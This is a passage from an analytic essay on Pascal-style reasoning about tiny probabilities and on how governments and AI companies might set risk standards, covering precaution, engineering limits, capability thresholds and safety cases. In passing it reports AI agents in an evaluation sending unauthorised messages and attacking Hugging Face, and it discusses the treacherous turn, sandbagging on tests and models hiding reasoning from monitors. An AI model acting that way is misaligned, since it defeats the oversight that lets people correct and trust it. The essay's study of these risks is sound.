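### What it costs to ignore small chances

Ignoring any outcome whose probability is below a threshold is a simple answer to the mugger, but the results depend on how people describe the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a disaster with a probability of one in 100,000 could happen in 20 equally likely ways. Someone who treats the disaster as a single outcome will take it into account, but someone who lists the 20 ways separately will ignore them all, because each has a probability of one in two million.

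*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a repair called *tail discounting*, which uses the most extreme outcomes at both ends of the scale only to break ties. An outcome counts as extreme if the chance of getting something at least that good, or at least that bad, is below the threshold. This avoids the problem of descriptions because it doesn't depend on whether each outcome is improbable by itself. But according to Cibinel (2023), any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to the sort of gamble it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

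A threshold also lets small risks accumulate. If 1,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a one in two million chance of disaster, and each ignores its own risk, together they create a risk of one in 2,000.

Beckstead and Thomas then argue that every alternative has a serious drawback. In their story, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with a 99.9% chance of working. He keeps offering swaps, and each new ticket is worth ten times as many years and is 99.9% as likely to work as the one before. Every swap looks excellent, but after about 693 the ticket has an even chance of working. After 50,000 it is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

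There are three ways to respond. Under a *reckless* theory, every swap is worth making, even if it means giving up a certain good for a minute chance of a vast one. Under a *timid* theory, some swap is not worth making, which implies that no increase in the reward, however large, could make up for a tiny loss of probability. The third response is to reject *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

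One kind of timid theory holds that extra years or lives add less and less value, up to a fixed limit. The value of helping people here can then depend on events that nobody can influence. If enough wonderful lives have already existed in a distant galaxy, the world's value is close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing to it. Reckless theories have a problem with infinite rewards, because they imply that any chance of one, however small, is better than every finite reward.

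Wilkinson (*In defence of fanaticism*) prefers to accept the reckless answer, at least in morality, though he admits that it looks bad. He calls this view *fanaticism*. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research that has a minute chance of enabling infinitely many blissful artificial lives. He argues that our reluctance to choose the research is poor evidence against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. He also answers Monton's point about our short lives by noting that many people make moral choices, so a policy of pursuing small chances of huge gains could succeed across all of them even if it fails for nearly everyone who follows it.

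That answer has limits. If the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, a number Wilkinson considers, everyone who will ever live on Earth could take such gambles and almost certainly gain nothing. He suggests that the world may contain infinitely many decision-makers, in which case some of the gambles would succeed, but the case for paying a mugger would then depend on a large assumption.

Tarsney defends a position between these views, according to a summary of his paper "Against Anti-Fanaticism". He thinks rational people may have incomplete preferences, so they can rationally take the long shot or decline it. This avoids the worst consequences of both views but gives little help to someone deciding what to do.

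### Which arguments about AI depend on this

The comparison with Pascal applies to only some arguments about AI. Hubinger's forecast of more than 10% within a decade is not a tiny probability. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction comes to 830 million expected deaths. Even the 0.12% from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study would come to about ten million if it all meant extinction. A rule that ignored probabilities below one in a million would exclude neither forecast, and people can find these figures alarming without counting future generations or accepting fanaticism.

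Many people who warn of AI catastrophe answer the mugging objection this way. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". It compares those who give such warnings to the engineers who warned NASA about the Challenger, and argues that the engineers' probabilities differed from those for AI only in degree, since nobody had run large statistical trials of the shuttle either. But the difference is considerable, because the engineers had a real rocket to examine and test, and a record of earlier flights.

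Critics can reply that an estimate of 5% is only as good as the evidence for it, and that a mugger could also claim a 5% chance that he is telling the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor think no one has given a sceptic good reason to accept such numbers, and Thorstad rejects the argument from instrumental convergence, on which many of these estimates partly rely. If these critics are right, the estimates may be far too high. But a rule about tiny probabilities can't settle this dispute, because it is about evidence.

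The comparison with Pascal fits only if the real risk is tiny, and arguing that is much harder than showing that 5% is unsupported. Suppose a critic's reasoning puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that this reasoning is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about one in 10,000. These numbers are again invented, and the same method could make almost any fear look reasonable. The method works better for AI than for a dropped pencil to the extent that someone has described a plausible way for AI to cause a catastrophe, and critics dispute how plausible it is.

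Tiny probabilities do arise when someone asks how much one person can reduce a risk. A donor to a safety laboratory might believe that the risk is 10% but that the donation lowers it by only one in a billion. Under a rule that ignores probabilities below a strict threshold, the donation would be worthless. But 10,000 donors giving the same amount might together lower the risk by one in 100,000, and the idea of a threshold doesn't determine whether to judge their donations separately or together. According to a summary of her paper, Petra Kosonen has argued that discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugger but does not defeat the case for giving priority to the far future.

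### How much is at stake

Some writers argue that even a tiny reduction in risk is worthwhile because so many people could live in the future. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would then be worth 100 million lives. Kent assumed a larger population and counted 10¹⁷ lives, so he proposed tightening his risk limit for colliders from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year.

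Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that these future people will exist only if humanity also survives every later danger. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need an average risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Yet many people who stress the value of the far future put the risk in this century alone at 15% to 20%. Even a tiny reduction in the total risk over a billion years may therefore require an enormous improvement in safety, most of it in centuries that people alive today can hardly influence.

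Thorstad draws a more surprising conclusion in *High risk, low reward*, which is that pessimism about extinction can make preventing it less valuable. Suppose each century is worth the same amount, v, and has the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, and adding up the value of all future centuries gives

v × (1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries like ours, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1%. Saving humanity this century while leaving later risks at 20% would therefore probably extend its future only briefly.

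The result depends on the risk staying the same. Many pessimists instead believe that we live in a *time of perils*, in which the risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity gets through. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% under different assumptions about later centuries. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth one hundredth of v/r, where r is the risk in each later century.

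| Risk in each later century | Value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 centuries |
| 1% | 1 century |
| 0.01% | 100 centuries |

The same achievement is worth 2,000 times as much in the bottom row as in the top one. All the values rise if future centuries are better or more populous than ours, but they are still far lower when continuing risk is high than when it is low. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support. A defender could answer that a superintelligence with good goals would protect humanity from later dangers, though this answer is also a forecast about a system nobody has built.

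Thorstad also criticises calculations that treat one danger as if it were the only one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what it would cost to save a year of life with a $250 billion programme that cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. One of their models gave a cost of between $31 and $1,600. When Thorstad assumed a total extinction risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rose to between $12,500 and $625,000, because many of the future people counted as saved would never be born if something else caused extinction first. When he assumed a total risk of 1% per century, the cost hardly changed. The correction should matter less for AI if AI accounts for most of the total risk, since making AI safe would then remove most of that risk.

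Thorstad's objections weaken arguments that multiply a tiny change in risk by a billion years of human life. They do much less to weaken the case for reducing a substantial risk to people who are already alive. Even the benefit in the top row of the table, 0.05 centuries, is not small. If ten billion people live in each century, it equals a 100-year life for each of 500 million people. A government that believed the 5% figure, and could lower the risk by a percentage point at reasonable cost, would have a strong reason to do so even if it took no view about the next billion years.

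## Standards for acting on estimates that cannot be verified

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if a government believed the risk of catastrophe was 5%, it would owe an explanation to citizens who didn't, and that it could not give them one.

### Reasons the public can assess

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If an official uses a forecast to justify forbidding a company to publish its AI models, the company and the researchers and small firms that wanted to use the models cannot ignore the ban as they could ignore the forecast, so the official owes them an explanation. The official has to get that explanation from the forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no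 forecaster has one that would persuade a sceptic.

The standard Narayanan and Kapoor apply to forecasts depends on what the government wants to do. They demand less of forecasts that only lead it to prepare for economic disruption. They also put the burden of proof on people who call for restrictions, who must answer the suspicion that their estimates are too high. But they decline to examine why estimates might be too low, because nobody uses a low estimate to restrict anyone's freedom.

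Officials can also interpret the same unexplained number very differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for figures about a thousand times lower.

Several readers of AI Snake Oil replied that doing nothing is also a policy. One argued that officials judge how likely a danger is whenever they decide what to prepare for. Another said that if a spaceship landed, people would expect the government to keep its crew away from the public until it knew more, even though nobody could estimate the chance that the crew was hostile. A third complained that the debate ignores the enormous downsides that restrictions might have.

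The replies show that both sides carry a burden of proof. A state that permits a dangerous activity exposes people to a risk they did not choose, and those people can ask for reasons too. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an estimate of "10%" is not a public reason by itself. Officials often have better reasons. For example, a government could cite the documented break-in at Hugging Face to justify requiring developers to report such incidents, without mentioning extinction. It would be much harder to justify halting AI development that way.

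### Forecasts as exercises of power

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz gives a different reason to distrust forecasts in her 2026 book *Prophecy*. In a summary of the book, *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, she tells how an astrologer of King Louis XI of France correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. The king decided to have the astrologer thrown out of a window, but first asked him how long he himself would live. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and Louis let him live.

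In a podcast interview, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), Véliz argues that people can use predictions to get what they want. She says that predictions sound like descriptions, but there are no facts about the future for them to describe. Many are veiled commands, as when "it's going to rain" means "take your umbrella". Predictions about people can also help bring about what they predict. If a financial agency announces that a country is heading for trouble, investors may pull out and cause that trouble.

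She also thinks officials helped drive the development of statistics because they had neither divine right nor votes, and needed another way to justify their decisions. Someone refused bail because of a prediction can't dispute it as they could dispute evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about p(doom).

Véliz's account fits some AI forecasts better than others. An executive who says that superintelligence is inevitable gives investors a reason to fund it and regulators a reason to give up. Most people who forecast extinction hope that their warnings will lead others to prevent it, though they may also want something for themselves, such as rules that would hurt a rival. America 2.0's *The Power of Predictions with Carissa Véliz* reports her view that warnings about killer robots distract from the danger that AI will help authoritarian governments.

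A forecaster's interests are a reason to check a forecast, but they don't show that it is false. Huang sells the chips that AI companies buy, so the same suspicion applies to his estimate of zero. Some forecasts, however, are very hard to check. Louis's astrologer predicted that he would die three days before the king, and Louis could have tested this only by killing him and waiting three days.

### The evidence dilemma

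Governments face a similar difficulty with AI. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026), which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped produce, calls it the *evidence dilemma*. If governments act before they have good evidence, they may adopt rules that do nothing or make matters worse, and that can be hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may occur before they act.

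The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied this to loss of control. If AI improves very fast and systems often hide their aims, it may be too late to do the necessary research and build oversight institutions by the time the risk is clear. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that the time to act is limited.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but also that waiting to observe severe harms before addressing them is not a viable plan. It therefore addresses some risks now and defers others until more is known about the capabilities behind them. This is reasonable if capabilities grow without large sudden jumps, as the paper assumes they usually do, but a jump could leave developers facing a risk they had put off.

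A government can also start by gathering evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this should be the first aim of AI regulation and lists 15 goals that would help people find and study risks. It warns that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as they did in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. The tobacco comparison is only partly fair to AI companies, because by 1965 doctors had strong statistical evidence that smoking caused cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence about extinction by AI.

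*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests insurance as another way to make companies account for the harm they might do to others. A reader of AI Snake Oil proposed judging how likely Meta thinks disasters are by how hard it fights laws that would make it liable for them. Another reader objected that markets cannot price the end of the world, though they can price the end of a company.

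### Expected value, maximin and precaution

More evidence may come too late, so governments also need a rule for deciding without it. Suppose a government can let AI companies carry on as they are, impose safeguards that slow them down, or halt the development of more powerful systems. For simplicity, assume that such systems would either stay under control or escape it. The table uses invented values and sets the value of a halt at zero in both cases.

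| Policy | If systems would stay under control | If systems would escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | −900 |
| Safeguards | 80 | −320 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

A government that maximises expected value needs to estimate p, the probability that systems would escape. Carrying on is worth 100 − 1,000p and safeguards are worth 80 − 400p. Carrying on is therefore best if p is below 3.3%, safeguards are best between 3.3% and 20%, and a halt is best above that. The estimate only has to be good enough to show which of these ranges p is in. If published forecasts were estimates of p, the 5% from the 2023 survey of researchers and Hubinger's 10% would both favour safeguards, while the superforecasters' 0.38% would favour carrying on.

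A government that can't place p in any band might use *maximin*, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Here that option is a halt, but maximin would also require a halt if the chance of escape were one in a billion. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who lived by maximin would turn down a good job in another city because the plane might crash on the way.

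In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the cases where maximin is reasonable. He took most of his conditions from John Rawls:

- the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could turn out unacceptably badly;
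- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case for the first condition, although they oppose restrictions on AI development. The second is doubtful, because a person with a disease that AI might help to cure cares a great deal about the difference between 0 and 100. Human extinction meets the third if anything does. Danaher was worried about the fourth when he complained that there are no agreed standards for what a superintelligence could do.

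The principle also works only if the cautious option guarantees a tolerable outcome. The safeguards in the table don't guarantee one, because systems might escape anyway, and neither would a real halt if another country kept developing AI.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, criticized broader forms of precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A rule against any action that might cause serious harm would forbid almost everything, including most precautions. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. A halt to AI research might let a less careful developer take the lead, or delay a medicine that would save millions of people. Sunstein thinks precaution seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. He accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also consider the costs and dangers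 of preventing them.

Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution should be held to the same standard as the activity it would restrict. Decision-makers first decide how serious a possible harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, to call for a precaution. If a plausible mechanism for catastrophe is enough to rule out continuing an activity, a plausible mechanism by which halting it would cause a catastrophe is enough to rule out the halt. If this standard rules out every option, they must require stronger evidence until at least one remains. If several remain, they should prefer the least costly.

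This answers Sunstein's objection that precaution must forbid everything. It won't produce agreement about AI, because people who disagree about whether to halt AI development usually also disagree about which mechanisms are plausible. But each side can use it to check whether the other is applying a looser standard to the dangers it already fears.

### Choosing what works across many estimates

A government could instead look for a policy that does acceptably well whichever estimate is right. Suppose it considers any p between 0.1% and 20% reasonable. For each p, it can calculate how far each policy falls short of the best one. Safeguards fall short by at most 20 points, a halt by up to 99, and carrying on by up to 100. Safeguards are therefore the *robust* choice, even though they are best for only part of the range.

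The result depends on the range and on the values in the table. If the government extended the range to 90% to allow for views like Yudkowsky's, safeguards could be 280 points worse than a halt. Whether safeguards would work is also in dispute. Analysts of climate and disaster risk handle such uncertainty by testing policies against many possible futures and several measures of success. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), it is largely unknown how well these methods would suit the most capable AI systems.

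Véliz advises people to "prepare, don't predict", though when her interviewer asked why people couldn't do both, she said they should. Preparing still requires some idea of what to prepare for, so a robust policy reduces but doesn't remove the need for a forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that fit a range of estimates, but they add the stricter requirement that these policies help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The safeguards in the table fail this test, because they leave us 20 points worse off if AI would have stayed under control anyway. A reader of their essay asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Carrying on fails that test, so no option in the table passes both. Some real policies might, such as better protection against the theft of AI models, which would be worth having even if AI always stayed under control. But nobody has shown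 that such policies would be enough if the risk were high.

### Limits for aircraft and reactors

Engineers in some industries have a simpler standard, which is to keep the risk below a limit that a regulator has set in advance. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those figures, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. American nuclear regulators also use a benchmark of about one case per 10,000 reactor-years for core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt.

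The aviation limit came from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system failures per ten million hours. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and divided the allowance equally among them.

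Engineers can check a design against the limit by calculating its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic systems, either of which is enough to control it, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours, well within the limit. But if one failure in 100 disables both, perhaps because the pipes run side by side, the aircraft loses both once in ten million hours, a hundred times the limit.

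Nuclear engineers do similar calculations with *fault trees*, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and *event trees*, which follow an initial fault forward to its possible results. They have data on how often pumps and valves fail, and the record of the world's reactors provides a rough check on the total estimated risk. Five reactor cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. The American benchmark of one per 10,000 reactor-years would imply two. However, many of the world's reactors never had to meet that benchmark, and three of the five meltdowns resulted from a single tsunami, the kind of shared cause that engineers can easily miss.

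They can also misjudge how serious a fault would be. Boeing expected pilots to react quickly to a fault in one of the 737 MAX's flight-control functions, so it did not class such a fault as catastrophic, and it let the function rely on one sensor at a time. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Aviation regulators don't apply their one-in-a-billion limit to software errors or assign those errors a probability, because testing for such a low rate would take too long. If a program runs for n hours without failing, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would therefore take three billion hours, or about 34 years on 10,000 machines. Regulators instead require stricter development and checking for the programs that matter most. Engineers would find it difficult to do the same for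 a neural network, because nobody wrote its steps as code that they could check line by line.

### Attempts to carry the limits over

Anyone applying the aviation limit to AI would first have to choose a unit of exposure. Airliners fly about 100 million hours a year in total. A million AI agents running continuously would work nearly nine billion hours a year, so a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would allow about nine a year. The aviation limit also concerns the loss of one aircraft. A limit on extinction would have to be far lower, and Kent's figures for colliders were already so low that no argument could support them with confidence.

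Some researchers start with smaller harms that have past data. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method of *probabilistic risk assessment* by Murray and colleagues (2025), who split a typical scenario into steps, estimate how often each succeeds without AI, and use test scores to judge how much AI helps. Researchers have used the method to build nine models of cyberattacks. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small firms, 2% succeed, and each success costs £100,000, for a yearly loss of £2 million. If AI lets them attempt 3,000 attacks and raises the success rate to 4%, the loss rises to £12 million.

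An outsider can dispute any of these numbers, and insurers could compare the total with their claims. The least secure step is inferring actual criminals' success rate from a test score. Loss of control has no record of ordinary cases to start from. Ziosi and colleagues say that modellers may then have to ask experts for estimates, although there is little research on how well this would work for AI. The result would be much like Carlsmith's six steps.

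In a 2024 paper on risk thresholds, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggested that companies set a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. They suggested using that limit mainly to decide which AI capabilities should trigger action, because people can measure capabilities more reliably than risks.

Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) must set their own criteria for when a risk is acceptable and compare their risk estimates with those criteria. According to Ziosi and colleagues, an estimate can be a range of probabilities and costs, or a word such as "moderate" or "critical". Developers must also leave a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, or people may get round the safeguards.

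Suppose a developer considers a model unacceptable if it can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 40% in tests. If users find tools after release that add 15 percentage points, it will complete 55%. A margin of 15 points would have lowered the limit in tests to 35% and stopped the release. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' own thresholds often have no such margin.

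European regulators can check whether a company followed its criteria. But each company writes its own, so two companies could make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply. In contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets one limit on catastrophic failures for all airlines and aircraft makers.

### Capability thresholds

Leading AI companies mostly rely on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability that trigger protective measures. For example, a company might require stronger security once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues found that Meta used its thresholds to determine when to stop development or withhold a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI set a series of rising thresholds, each with its own safeguards.

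These thresholds measure what a model can do in tests, but they don't measure motives. The harm a model does also depends on who can use it, how many of those users want to cause harm, and how well their targets can defend themselves. A model that doubles an attacker's chance of success is more dangerous with 1,000 attackers than with ten, although its test score is the same.

The company usually does the testing, sometimes with outside evaluators. Its claims are easier to refute than a p(doom), because a user can disprove a claim that a model cannot do something by getting the model to do it. It is harder to tell when a model has deliberately done badly on a test.

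Many companies also judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds compared with some baseline. If the baseline is the company's previous model or a competitor's, total risk can grow without anyone noticing. If each new model is 20% riskier than the last and the company accepts the increase every time, the risk after ten models is about six times as high. European transport regulators use a similar comparison, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, which prevents this gradual increase.

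Risks can also accumulate within one model. Ten independent dangers with a 1% chance each create nearly a 10% chance that at least one occurs, but companies mostly judge each danger separately in their frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is unclear how to combine risks as different as a cyberattack and a loss of public trust, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to make the whole model unacceptable.

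### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the operator. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguish four arguments that an AI developer could make for the safety of a system: it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its controls would stop it if it tried, it would behave well even if it could get away with behaving badly, and trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. As systems improve, the argument from weakness becomes harder to make, and developers have to rely more on controls and good behaviour. The argument from good behaviour faces the problem of the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only until it is powerful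 enough to get away with behaving badly.

A good safety case states its premises clearly enough for others to challenge them, so people can discover some errors before a catastrophe. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that later attacked Hugging Face. If it had written a safety case for that evaluation, one premise would presumably have been that the agents could not exchange messages. The first unauthorised message board, in June, would have refuted that premise weeks before the attack, and a reviewer could then have insisted on a new argument before testing resumed.

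But people can write a safety case to support a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case should have found the danger. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 condemned the case as full of errors and said it had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. The manufacturer drew up the case and an outside company advised on it, so involving a second organisation was not enough. A reviewer needs access to the evidence, the skill to judge it and the freedom to reject the case.

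In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well as for the release of finished models. Starting that early makes sense because the main model in the July attack was an internal research model, so a case written for a public release would have come too late. A case for training is also harder to write, because it has to cover a system whose abilities and motives are still changing. It could have an expiry point, such as a level of ability beyond which training must stop until someone has reviewed the argument again. The proposal will be most useful if the person who can stop a training run does not depend on the run's success.

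### What "low" means

Companies also publish overall judgements in words. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low". A company has little commercial reason to announce that its products have become riskier, so the change deserves some credence. The "low" rating is compatible with Hubinger's forecast of more than 10%, because he was forecasting for systems that might exist within the next decade.

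These words summarize the company's judgment, based on its tests, its monitoring and its view of what the model could do if it tried, rather than a measured frequency. Unless the company attaches numbers to them, readers can tell that the assessed risk has gone up but not by how much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change solves this problem by giving its phrases fixed ranges, so that "very unlikely" means a probability of 10% or less. A 1% chance of disaster is low by everyday standards, but it would be appalling if the disaster would kill everyone.

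Anthropic both judges the risk and decides how much of the evidence others may see. It asked METR to review an earlier report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users or developers, and METR agreed with the conclusion but not with every argument for it. Reviewers can find bad arguments this way, but they can't show that "low" is the right rating. A year without a catastrophe wouldn't show it either, because such a year is likely whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.01%. Critics can get further by asking the company to say in advance which observations would make it change the rating, such as a model hiding its reasoning from monitors.

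Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend giving a range of probabilities together with a judgement of whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. This would help readers distinguish an insurer's 5% from Carlsmith's 5%. The paper studied tests of bias in hiring software, where the stakes are much smaller but the reporting problem is similar. In 75% of cases, researchers had reported their results without any estimate of how much they might vary.

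If Anthropic reported its assessments this way, readers could tell whether the move to "low" meant that its models had become more dangerous or that its evidence of their safety had weakened. More dangerous models need stronger safeguards, but if the evidence has weakened, the company also needs better tests to know which safeguards would be enough.
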